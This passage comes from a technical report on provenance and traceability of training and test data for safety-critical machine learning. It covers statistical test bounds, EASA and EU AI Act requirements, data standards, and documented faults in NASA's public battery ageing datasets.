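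| Completeness | Images for each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | Too few images had heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones | Which images are synthetic, and how the team made them |
| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it | Labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample | Who drew the boxes, under what instructions |
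| Balance | Equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code | Wildlife warnings were scarce, so the team merged them into one class; it also discarded surplus speed-limit signs | Very little, because anyone can count the labels |

Removing signs that don't exist in Britain from the German images satisfies the written requirement, but Germans drive on the right, so most of the remaining signs stand on the wrong side of the road for a British car. This may or may not affect the detector, and a reviewer who didn't know where the images came from might never think to ask whether it does.

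Most of the provenance in AMLAS is in the data generation log, where the team records how it collected, processed and extended the data, and why. If the team reuses a public dataset, or films from a vehicle that is only similar to the real one, it has to explain in the log why the data is still valid. The history of the data can also be direct evidence of accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers of a satellite system for spotting bush fires could ensure that at least three people agreed on each label. The team documents in a separate verification log how it kept the final test data away from the developers.

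The diagram of the argument, however, shows the data generation log as context, not evidence. Context states the conditions under which a claim holds, and the pattern has no place for evidence that the log is true. A team could complete every box while relying on a log that nobody had checked. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a separate argument may be appropriate for the adequacy of the system and environment descriptions, and the log should have one too. They also concede that how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds is still an open question. For instance, a team can easily check that a dataset contains equal numbers of every road sign, but would find it hard to derive that rule from the hazard of missing a stop sign.

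### The objection from testing

A sceptical engineer can accept all of this and still argue that the source of the data stops mattering once the network is trained, because a trained network is a fixed calculation. If two laboratories arrive at identical weights, one with immaculate records and the other with none, their networks will give identical answers to the same inputs. In this view, the error rate is what matters, and engineers can measure it by testing the finished network without examining its internals or its origin.

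Relying on test results is respectable practice. For the computer that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure per thousand demands. The evidence for careful development is weaker. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that there is little hard evidence that the practices recommended in safety standards make software more reliable. If keeping records of training data is another such practice, test results seem a better basis for confidence.

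Tests also yield a number. Suppose the battery network fails whenever it overstates a cell's health by more than five points, and let *q* be the unknown probability of failure on any one use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *q*, and the chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. If the network passes all of them, engineers look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

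(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test run in twenty would finish without a failure. The calculation does not use the training data, so the bound would hold even if someone had fabricated that data.

### What the calculation assumes about the tests

The result depends on assumptions, which Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, quote from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The mix of tests must equal the mix of demands in use, the tests must be independent of one another, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect a failure. (The standard also asks for more than 100 tests and no failures, which the example satisfies.)

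Consider the mix of tests. Suppose the 3,000 tests cover conditions that make up 90 per cent of the battery's use, and the rest is winter driving, which nobody tested. In the tested part the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. In the untested part nothing rules out failure every time. By Bishop and Povyakalo's method the bound becomes:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.1%

That is a hundred times worse, although the network and its test results are the same. The tests leave open the possibility that the network fails on one use in ten, but they do not show that it does. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. Even 30,000 tests without a failure on the same 90 per cent of use would lower the bound only to 10.01 per cent.

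Relatively few extra tests in the neglected conditions can help somewhat. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, engineers divide 3,000 failure-free tests among five classes of demand, and one rare class receives only six. If the classes occur in use as often as in the tests, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.1 per cent. If the rare class instead makes up about 10 per cent of use, the bound rises to 4 per cent. Another 300 failure-free tests in that class alone would cut it to 0.22 per cent. Engineers can choose these extra tests only if they know which conditions each existing test came from.

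The mix of cases in the test data also affects ordinary accuracy scores. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a program that recognises cats correctly 95 per cent of the time and dogs 85 per cent. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94 per cent accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure there is 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have found it by weighting the results for cats and dogs by that ratio. The same correction would help users of AMLAS, because Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. Such a set is good for finding faults, but it can be used to estimate the pass rate on the road only if somebody can sort the images by condition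 and reweight the results.

Tests on battery data may also not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are stretches of readings from 30 cells, 100 from each. If the network fails because of some peculiarity of a cell, all the stretches from that cell may pass or fail together. In the extreme case, the engineers have run only 30 independent tests, and the same formula gives a bound of 9.5 per cent. Anyone who tests on NASA's public data faces this problem because it covers a small number of cells. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assessors can build their doubts about independence into a conservative bound. But to decide how much to doubt independence, assessors need to know how many cells the test data came from and whether those cells were from the same batch.

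Failures are easy to detect in a reactor, where every simulated incident should trigger a shutdown. For the battery network, whether an estimate has failed is judged against the laboratory's measurement. If a current sensor reads 2 per cent high, a cell with a true health of 93.1 per cent gets a label nearly two points too high. An estimate of 99.1 per cent is then a clear failure, six points above the true health, but it passes because it is only about four points above the label. If the same sensor also supplied the training labels, the network will have learned the sensor's error, and the test will not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long runs of simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and about how to tell right answers from wrong ones more important.

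To settle any of these matters, engineers have to find out which vehicles or laboratories the test data came from, how many cells it covers, and which instruments recorded it. Even if they test only on fresh readings from the bus fleet, which is a good idea, somebody has to be able to support the claim that the readings came from that fleet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends judging data from real-world use by whether the records are authentic, recent and traceable to versions of the system. If engineers retrained the network in March, a year of trouble-free service by the previous version is weak evidence for the new one.

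A recent case in medical research involved test results without this support. The editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on predicting strokes because its authors could give no further information about the origin or accuracy of the public dataset they had used to both train and assess their models (*Retraction Note*, Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The editors therefore no longer trusted the results. All the authors disagreed with the retraction.

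Gibson, White and colleagues, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, identified two datasets, on stroke and diabetes, on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Neither met any of nine criteria for data provenance, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that publicised the study. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the researchers found 124 published papers based on the two datasets. The stroke dataset is still in use. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that researchers who used it in a new preprint defended their choice in July on the grounds that it is "widely adopted".

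None of this proves that the stroke records are false. But if somebody had invented them, a model could still score well on a held-out portion, because that portion would follow the same invented pattern. The score would measure only how well the model predicts other records in the same file, and would not be evidence of how well it works for real patients.

### What the history of the training data still adds

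The testing objection therefore largely holds for training data but not for test data. If engineers have 3,000 clean, independent and well-documented tests from real use, the history of the training data does not improve the 0.1 per cent bound. It does help them show that the bound is valid, which requires that the developers did not train on the test cells. Engineers can check this only by comparing the identities of the cells in both sets.

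Training data matters more when a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is too high, because showing a lower rate by testing can take too long. If a fleet of 500 buses makes one battery-health estimate per bus per day, a 0.1 per cent failure rate means one badly overstated estimate about every two days. To bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in a million, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure. At roughly an hour per discharge, that would take some 340 years on a single test channel, not counting the time needed to age the cells. Aircraft requirements can be far stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers would have to run one copy for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years,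 before expecting one failure. Running 10,000 copies would reduce that to 114 years.

For failures this rare, engineers need evidence besides tests, and the training data can supply some. If the data include no worn cells below freezing, engineers have good reason to distrust the network's estimates for such cells, even if no test has failed. They can then forbid that use until they have more data, as Banks and Ashmore suggest for the drone in conditions where few landings exist. The presence of cold, worn cells in the data is weaker evidence that the estimates are sound, because the network can still learn the wrong thing from them. Hawkins and colleagues warn that leaving requirements implicit in the data is a particular problem for rare events, and they expect developers to write concrete safety requirements for such events.

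Provenance also offers some protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small part of the training data. A clever attacker would target inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use, so tests that represent ordinary use would probably miss the damage. Engineers have a better chance of noticing the tampering if they know who supplied each file and can check whether anyone has changed it since.

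Even thorough records of a model's training data can't establish its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini treat good development practice as evidence that a program might contain no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails less than once in a given number of uses. Neural networks can't be assumed free of faults even with good development practice because, as Wiesbrock points out, they always retain some errors. Engineers can use good data records to decide where to test more thoroughly and which uses to forbid, but the records can't replace the tests.

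Provenance records are most useful after a failure. Suppose the network overstates the health of a dozen cells during testing. Finding the cause would be better than adding those cells to the training data and retraining until the network gets them right, because Hawkins and colleagues warn that a network can learn to avoid individual failures while remaining open to others of the same kind. Data attribution techniques, which estimate which training examples most influenced an output, may point to a few hundred suspicious labels. If the laboratory recorded which tester channel produced each label, an engineer may find that they all came from channel 6, recalibrate it, and correct every label it produced, including those that have not yet caused a visible failure.

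## What regulators and standards require

An engineer can trace a dozen bad labels to channel 6 only if somebody recorded the channel at the time, perhaps years earlier and in another organisation. The people who do this work may not be the ones who later benefit from it, so regulators have begun to ask for such records. The most explicit wording comes from aviation, in EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024).

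EASA can refer to the concept paper in individual certification projects, so it matters to a company seeking approval, which EASA calls the applicant. The paper is not law, and EASA warns that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Each objective describes something the applicant should do, and many have an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept.

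### EASA's objectives on data

The table covers the provisions most directly related to the history of data. DM-07-4 and DM-07-5 are means of compliance with a broader objective, DM-07, under which the applicant verifies the data at every stage of handling. The last column contains invented examples for the battery network.

| Provision | What the applicant should do | What the battery team could show |
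|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write requirements for the data, including the ability to determine its origin and to trace it through every operation | "Every health label shall come from a full discharge on a calibrated tester, and its record shall name the cell and channel" |
| DM-01 | Identify the sources, and collect data that fits the operational design domain and the data requirements | A list of laboratories and fleets, with the temperatures and states of health that each one covers |
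| DM-04 | Define and document the pre-processing | The rule for deleting faulty readings, and the rows it deleted |
| DM-07-4 | Trace the datasets unambiguously to the source data, including intermediate data, and show that each operation is reproducible | A program that turns the raw logs into the final labels and gives the same labels on another computer |
| DM-07-5 | Check that the training, validation and test data are as independent as the data requirements say | Lists of serial numbers, with no cell in more than one set |
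| CM-01 | Put the data and the tools that transformed it under configuration management | Version numbers and hashes for the raw logs, the three datasets and the program |

DA-04 matters most, because the applicant later checks the data against the requirements written at this stage. EASA bases its list on ED-76A, an older standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. People in aviation therefore cared about the origin of data long before neural networks, since a wrong runway coordinate is dangerous no matter how good the software that reads it is.

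DA-04 has separate entries for the ability to determine where data came from and for traceability from that origin to the final operation. EASA's means of compliance use "traceability" only for the ability to determine origin, so a careful applicant should write a separate requirement for each.

The applicant, not EASA, decides how accurate the labels must be and how far back the trace must go, and must then validate those choices under another objective, DA-07. EASA lists accuracy, annotation and representativeness separately from origin, since a known origin guarantees none of them. It also lists timeliness, meaning confidence that the data will still apply when the system is in use. For example, if a battery maker changes its electrolyte but keeps the model name, an old dataset can become unsuitable even though its records are unchanged.

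DM-07-4 requires operations on data to be reproducible, not the original measurement. Adding up a logged discharge is easy to reproduce, but hand editing is not, because two technicians who delete readings that look wrong will probably delete different ones. A technician who edits by hand therefore has to record either the rule used or a list of the deleted rows. EASA adds that traceability is particularly important where developers clean or transform the data.

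An applicant also needs to know the data's history to check the data for errors. EASA's list of possible errors includes faults already present in a source, differences between the sensors used in design and in operation, reliance on a single source, and mistakes in cleaning or annotation. Few of these are visible in a finished table of voltages and health figures.

Under DM-07-5, the test data for safety-related applications should have no data point in common with the training and validation data. That is too weak for batteries, because two stretches of readings taken an hour apart from the same cell have no point in common but are nearly the same example. A team could put one in the training data and the other in the test data, pass the literal check and still have leakage. The applicant can prevent this through its own independence requirement under DA-04, which the check also covers.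 For the battery network, that requirement should be that no cell, and preferably no production batch, supplies both training and test data.

CM-01 subjects data to the controls that engineers already use for drawings and source code, including version numbers, approval of changes, problem reports and a stated retention period. The means of compliance covers the collected data, the finished datasets and all the tools that transformed one into the other. For an aircraft that flies for thirty years, this could mean keeping a small conversion program, and a computer able to run it, for decades.

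### Data that somebody else collected

An applicant can't trace a downloaded public dataset the same way it would trace its own data. EASA allows for this in a note to DA-04. For outside data, whether from an open archive or obtained under a contract, the applicant may "restrict the stage in the pipeline considered as the origin". The applicant should then clarify how the data was managed between its real origin and the stage treated as the origin.

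Suppose the battery team downloads an archive of discharge logs from a university. A full trace would run from each label to its log, then to the tester channel and the current sensor. Under the note, the team can instead treat the downloaded archive as the origin. Everything the team does to the archive afterwards must still be traceable and reproducible, but for anything that happened earlier, the team only has to provide an explanation.

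EASA does not say how detailed the explanation must be. The most sensible reading is that the detail depends on the other data requirements, because the note changes only what counts as the origin. A team that requires labels accurate to one percentage point still needs evidence about the current sensor, whichever file it calls the origin. The second half of the note would add almost nothing if attaching the university's one-page description were always enough, and the first half would give no relief if the team had to account for every sensor and every deleted row.

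In practice, someone who downloads a public dataset for a safety-related use would have to do roughly the following:

1. Keep an untouched copy of the archive with its address, version, download date and hash, and declare this copy the origin.
2. Collect everything the publishers wrote about the tests, including papers, notes inside the files and any corrections.
3. Compare this with the facts on which a label depends, such as the stopping voltage, the calibration and the reference capacity, and list what is missing.
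4. Recalculate the labels from the raw readings, if the archive contains them.
5. For each remaining gap, find other evidence, restrict the use of the data or leave the data out.

The fourth step addresses labels that weren't made to the applicant's requirements. EASA expects every label to follow annotation requirements that the applicant wrote and reviewed. An applicant that pays an outside company for labels can supply those requirements in advance, but a university that published its labels ten years ago did not work from them. Recalculation brings the labels under the applicant's control, although it can't correct data from a faulty sensor.

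An applicant who obtains data under a contract is in a stronger position than one who downloads it, because the contract can require the supplier to provide calibration certificates and report errors found later. Publishers of open data usually promise neither. NASA's battery ageing files are external data for everyone outside NASA, and what an applicant could explain about them depends on what NASA recorded.

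The team could also use the archive only for training and test the network on newly measured cells. DA-04 also covers training data, so the team would still have to explain the gaps in the archive's history, but much less would depend on that explanation.

### Models that somebody else trained

EASA has three further objectives for finished models that companies buy or download. Under RU-01, the applicant assesses the effects of reusing a model before integrating it. The assessment covers whether the model's intended behaviour, performance and design domain match the new application, whether its technical documentation is adequate, whether licences restrict its use, and what level of development rigour it needs. Under RU-02, the applicant analyses whether the model's functions suit the new component. Under RU-03, the applicant identifies unneeded functions and prepares to deactivate them.

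EASA asks for much less about training data when the applicant acquires a model that is already trained. In that case, requirements written under DA-04 concern the test data, and the applicant collects and prepares only a test set. A team that trains a network on a public battery dataset has to account for that dataset, but a team that downloads a network already trained on it has to do so only to the extent that "adequate technical documentation" requires it.

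One argument for this arrangement is that a buyer often can't obtain the seller's training data and can test the model without it. But if the seller trained on the public archive and the buyer tests on it, the score will be too high, and the buyer can't detect the overlap from its own records. The buyer therefore needs at least a list of the seller's training data, or test cells measured after the model was built, which the seller can't have trained on.

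In transfer learning, developers take a trained model and train it further on a smaller set of their own data. EASA applies nearly all the data objectives to the new data, and RU-02 and RU-03 to the original model. A team might fully document its own forty cells while knowing almost nothing about the thousands used to train the original model. EASA asks for specific attention to the original model's version and documentation but sets no separate objective on the origin of its training data.

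Applicants can also reuse an approved model. If it moves to another place, for example from one airport to another, EASA expects the data requirements to stay the same and the applicant to collect data for whatever differs. Moving the battery network from buses in Spain to buses in Finland would call for new winter data. If only the computer changes, for example to one with a faster processor, EASA expects no new data collection.

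### What is in force in December 2026

None of EASA's AI-specific documents is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

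EASA's description of the NPA sets out much the same data requirements as the concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists data traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls, labelling where necessary and continuing verification. The training, validation and test data must also represent the conditions in which the system will operate. The main change is that the concept paper's objectives would become part of a regulatory framework.

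EASA would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. This would make tracing much easier, because each approved network would correspond to one fixed dataset. If a battery network adjusted its weights after every journey, each vehicle would soon have its own network with its own data history.

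EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as extending Issue 02 to more techniques and to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all. In the announcement, EASA mentions no change to the data objectives for networks trained on labelled examples, such as the battery network.

Reinforcement learning, one of the added techniques, raises a new problem for provenance. A program that learns by trial and error generates its own experience, often in a simulator, so there may be no collected dataset to trace. The closest equivalent would be a record of the simulator's version, its settings and the evidence that it behaves like the real machine.

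The joint industry standard ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, also remains a draft. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the drafting committee reports that the first ballot on the American side drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives a target of June 2027 for the supporting information and the use-case document. If the committee meets its December target for the standard itself, applicants will have the standard for six months before they have these companion documents on how to apply it.

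Some authorities are using the ideas before the rules exist. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends that they ask applicants about data sources before discussing detailed routes to approval. It also suggests asking how applicants selected, labelled and protected their datasets. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* builds on EASA's guidance for the simplest applications and includes the same aim of a framework for managing data.

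### Stricter demands for more dangerous failures

EASA expects data requirements to become stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. For example, in a low-criticality application it might let the test set share a certain proportion of its data with the other datasets, but at higher criticality it expects strict independence. Some relaxation may be reasonable for a network that only suggests a maintenance date. Even then, the shared examples make the test score less informative, and the applicant has no way to calculate what proportion is harmless.

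The same principle covers AI tools that people use in their work. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is reliable, if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If the battery team used an AI program to delete faulty readings and an engineer reviewed every deletion, the program might not need qualification. Without that review, it would need qualification to a level that matched the risk.

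SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of their draft standard to supervised offline learning and to development assurance level C or below, on a scale where A is the most demanding. Engineers must assess the hazards first, and they may not use the standard if the result is level A or B. A network that indicates when a battery needs replacing could fall within the limit, but one whose error could leave a pilot without the energy for a second approach might not, and more thorough data records would not make it eligible.

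### Goals without an accepted method

EASA's concept paper lists several methods for judging whether data is representative. For simple quantities such as temperature, an applicant can use standard statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For traceability, the paper gives a goal, a requirement that operations be reproducible, and one explanatory note. It does not prescribe a file format, a minimum list of facts to record, or a test of whether a trace is good enough. An applicant could use the W3C model, a versioned manifest or a well-kept spreadsheet, and would learn during the project whether EASA accepted the choice.

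*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* also criticizes regulators more generally for offering no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Leaving the format open has advantages, because a prescribed format could become outdated within a few years, and one designed for images might have no field for a stopping voltage. But without guidelines, two applicants with equally good data can't predict whether EASA will treat them alike.

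Even where EASA suggests a method, it may be impractical. To check completeness, an applicant can divide the design domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the examples in each. For the battery network, take eleven bands of temperature, six of state of health, five of current, ten of state of charge and four of calendar age:

11 × 6 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 13,200 boxes

A team with 3,000 stretches of readings would leave more than three quarters of the boxes empty, even if each stretch fell in a different box. The team may ignore combinations that never occur, but somebody has to decide which those are. Finer bands or more conditions quickly increase the number of boxes. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems (2026)* calls the evidence of completeness "a significant engineering hurdle" for this reason. EASA expects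 applicants to combine several methods case by case, with extensive expert judgement.

EASA asks that tests of the trained network's performance cover all pairs of conditions. That is far easier, because the same five conditions form only 499 pairs of bands. But a test set can cover every pair and still miss a combination of three. It might include cells that are cold and worn, cold and nearly empty, and worn and nearly empty, but none that are all three, which is when a driver relies on the estimate most.

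### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as safety components of certain products and programs that sort job applications. Providers must manage their training, validation and test data in ways appropriate to the system's purpose. In the text published by Better Regulation, these practices include "data collection processes and the origin of data", as well as labelling, cleaning and other preparation. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative, according to the wording in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025).

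The main evidence is a technical file, which under Annex IV of the Act includes, where relevant, the provenance of the datasets and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. A provider has to manage and describe the origin of its data, but does not have to link every item to its source or show that each operation is reproducible, both of which DM-07-4 requires of an applicant. VDE's *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes traceability of data as fundamental to the law, which suggests a stricter requirement than Article 10 imposes.

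Article 10 does not apply yet. Providers were due to comply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but the EU amended the Act to postpone both dates. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments in June. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

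Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 instead requires EU authorities to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules. EASA proposed NPA 2025-07 in response, so aviation law will probably require aircraft makers to manage the origin of data. The Act similarly leaves cars to their own type-approval rules.

### Standards in other sectors

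Outside aviation, several standards bodies have published documents on data for machine learning. ISO/IEC 5259 is a series on data quality for any industry. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and IEC PAS 63621 covers data for AI in medical devices. PAS stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO or IEC can publish faster than a full standard. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) has issued a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, publishes Data Safety Guidance, which covers all kinds of data, not only data used to train neural networks.

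| Document | Standing in December 2026 | Main evidence about data |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding | Traces from datasets to sources; reproducible operations; version control |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but not yet applicable | Technical file describing origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Published, voluntary | Measurements of data quality, and a managed process for improving it |
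| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | Safety argument, with an analysis of how faults in the datasets could lead to harm |
| IEC PAS 63621 | Published in 2026, voluntary | Records of each stage in the life of the data, from planning to decommissioning |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Published handbook of recommendations | Whatever the customer for the spacecraft writes into the contract |
| Data Safety Guidance | Published, voluntary | Assessment of which properties of the data could contribute to an accident, and how the team protects them |

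ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, and no regulator will refuse a product merely because its maker used a different document. However, a car maker may require it in contracts, and a court may later ask why a supplier ignored it.

The medical specification is the closest of these to EASA's approach. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* lists accuracy, completeness, representativeness, integrity and traceability among its subjects, so a manufacturer has to consider both the record of the data and whether the data suits the intended medical use. It also includes decommissioning, which is sensible because if a hospital withdraws its scans, the manufacturer needs to know which models were trained on them.

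ISO/IEC 5259 differs most from EASA's approach in its emphasis on measurement. According to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, a European technical report draws on Part 2 of the series as one of its models of data quality. Measurements are easy to compare between datasets or suppliers, but a high overall score can hide gaps in the few cases that matter most, such as the cold, worn cells.

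ISO/PAS 8800 and the Data Safety Guidance avoid this problem by starting from the harm that flawed data could cause. Under the Data Safety Guidance, engineers go through a list of properties, including accuracy, completeness and traceability, and consider what would happen if the data lost each one. They then set an assurance level according to how severe and likely the harm would be. For the battery network, a lost date of purchase might delay a warranty claim, but a wrong reference capacity could make every worn cell look healthier than it is. The team would therefore put most of its effort into verifying the reference capacity, whereas a checklist might have given both entries equal weight.

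## NASA's battery ageing data: what it contains and what its record leaves out

NASA offers three public collections of battery ageing data: an original set of 34 single cells, a set of 28 cells discharged at random currents, and a newer set of 26 two-cell packs. An applicant has to account for the data's history before the download, especially for the original set, because so much later work is based on it. *Lithium-ion battery data and where to find it* (dos Reis, Strange and colleagues, 2021) describes the original set as the first public battery dataset and a strong influence on later research.

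### The original 34 cells

The original tests took place at the Prognostics Center of Excellence, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center that works on predicting when equipment will fail. The group wanted records of many cells running to failure, which others could use to develop forecasts of remaining useful life.

NASA's catalogue page for the data, *Li-ion Battery Aging Datasets*, describes a custom-built test rig. A programmable power supply charged the cells, an electronic load discharged them, and a chamber controlled the temperature, while software collected about ten readings a second. The commercial lithium-ion cells were rated at 2 ampere-hours and were the common 18650 size (18 mm across and 65 mm long).

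Each file lists charges, discharges and impedance tests. In an impedance test, the rig passes an alternating current through the cell at many frequencies and measures how the voltage responds, to estimate the cell's internal resistances.

Cells 5, 6, 7 and 18 appear often in later papers. According to the notes for these four, reproduced in Fei's *Lithium-ion battery data set*, the rig charged each cell at 1.5 amperes up to 4.2 volts, then held it there until the current dropped to 20 milliamperes. It then discharged the cell at a steady 2 amperes, stopping at 2.7 volts for cell 5, 2.5 for cells 6 and 18, and 2.2 for cell 7. The manufacturer recommended stopping at 2.7 volts, but NASA discharged the other three further to see how deep discharge ages a cell.

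Other cells ran at higher or lower temperatures, or at different currents. *Modeling and Analysis on Efficiency Degradation of Lithium-ion Batteries* (Lin and Li, 2023) and *SambaMixer* (Olalde-Verano, Kirch and colleagues, 2024) together list the conditions for 26 of the 34 cells.

| Surrounding temperature | Discharge current | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | Steady 2 A | 5, 6, 7, 18, 36 |
| 24 °C | 4 A, pulsed every 20 seconds | 25 to 28 |
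| 24 °C | Steady 4 A | 33, 34 |
| 43 °C | Steady 4 A (but see below for cell 31) | 29 to 32 |
| 4 °C | Steady 1 A | 45 to 48 |
| 4 °C | Steady 2 A | 53 to 56 |
| 24 °C, later 43 °C | 4 A, then 1 A, then 2 A | 38 to 40 |

According to NASA's general description, every test ended when the cell had lost 30 per cent of its rated capacity, going from 2 ampere-hours to 1.4. This can't be right for every cell. Olalde-Verano and colleagues list the capacity of each cell at the start of its tests, and four of the cells tested at 4 °C were already below 1.4 ampere-hours. Cell 45 started at 0.928, or 46 per cent of its rating.

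The cold probably explains most of the low starting capacity, since a cold cell delivers less charge. But NASA does not describe what happened to the cells before their first recorded run, so earlier wear is also possible. Dividing each capacity by 2.0 to make labels would train the battery network to treat a cell at the start of its tests as having a health of 46 per cent. If the cell was only cold, that label is wrong in the conditions a bus fleet meets in winter.

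NASA defines the capacity field as the capacity "for discharge till 2.7V", but the discharges of cells 6, 7 and 18 continued below that voltage, so it is unclear whether their recorded capacities include the charge delivered after 2.7 volts. The files also contain current, voltage and time, so an engineer can calculate the charge delivered to 2.7 volts and over the full discharge, then see which total matches the recorded capacity.

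### Random loads and second-hand cells

Steady discharges are easy to compare, but batteries in service rarely discharge at a constant current. In 2014 Bole, Kulkarni and Daigle of NASA Ames released a second data set, in which a computer changed the current at random. NASA's *Randomized Battery Usage 2* (2025) covers one of that set's seven groups of four cells. The rig charged these cells to 4.2 volts and discharged them to 3.2 volts at random currents between 0.5 and 4 amperes. After every fifty cycles, it ran reference charges and discharges to measure the cells' health.

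In the first group the rig both charged and discharged the cells at random. It changed the current every five minutes and ran the reference tests after 1,500 changes, or about five days, according to NASA (2022). In four later groups the current changed every minute, with either high or low currents more likely. Two of these groups, in NASA's *Randomized Battery Usage 4* (2025) and *Randomized Battery Usage 6*, ran at about 40 °C.

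The other two groups have misleading titles. NASA calls one "High Temperature Right-Skewed" in *Randomized Battery Usage 5* (2022) and the other "Low-Temperature Left-Skewed" in *Randomized Battery Usage 7* (2022), but the data files are named "Skewed_High_Room_Temp" and "Skewed_Low_Room_Temp". "High" and "low" in the file names surely refer to the currents, and whoever wrote the titles seems to have applied them to the temperature. The review by dos Reis and colleagues supports this reading because it lists only room temperature and 40 °C as test temperatures. An engineer who needs cold-weather data might well download the "Low-Temperature" group and get four cells tested at room temperature.

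The randomised data also contains faults. *Battery health prediction under generalized conditions using a Gaussian process transition model* (2018) drew on 950 reference discharges, about 34 per cell, but left out cells 16 and 17 because some of their cycles had a negative duration. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) shows voltages in NASA's dynamic-load data outside the stated range of 3.2 to 4.2 volts.

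Checking the files' integrity would not reveal either fault. BSEBench's *NASA PCoE Randomized Battery Usage Data Set raw mirror* is a copy of the randomised set, with a SHA-256 hash for each of its seven archives. BSEBench checked the archives against the hashes published by its source, the research archive Zenodo, but states that nobody has validated the contents. The dataset's records also disagree. Zenodo lists a publication date of 2014 and a Creative Commons licence, while NASA's catalogue lists 2022 and describes the data as a US government work.

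The third set has a much better record. In *An Accelerated Life Testing Data set for Lithium-Ion Batteries*, Fricke, Nascimento and colleagues wanted data that better reflected the heavy loads in drones and electric aircraft. They joined cells in pairs and discharged most of the packs at 9.3 to 19 amperes, which heated some above 100 °C. When one cell in a pack failed, they could pair the working cell with one left from another pack and test the new pair at a lower current. According to NASA's *Randomized and Recommissioned Battery Dataset* (2023), the University of Central Florida built the rig and NASA hosts the data.

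Fricke and colleagues name the cell (Samsung's INR18650-25R), its chemistry and its rated capacity of 2.5 ampere-hours. They measured the remaining capacity with a 2.5-ampere reference discharge after every 20 heavy ones. They also describe what went wrong:

- Two packs under the same 14.3-ampere load reached about 80 and 65 °C. Somebody had glued each temperature sensor on by hand, which adds variation between packs.
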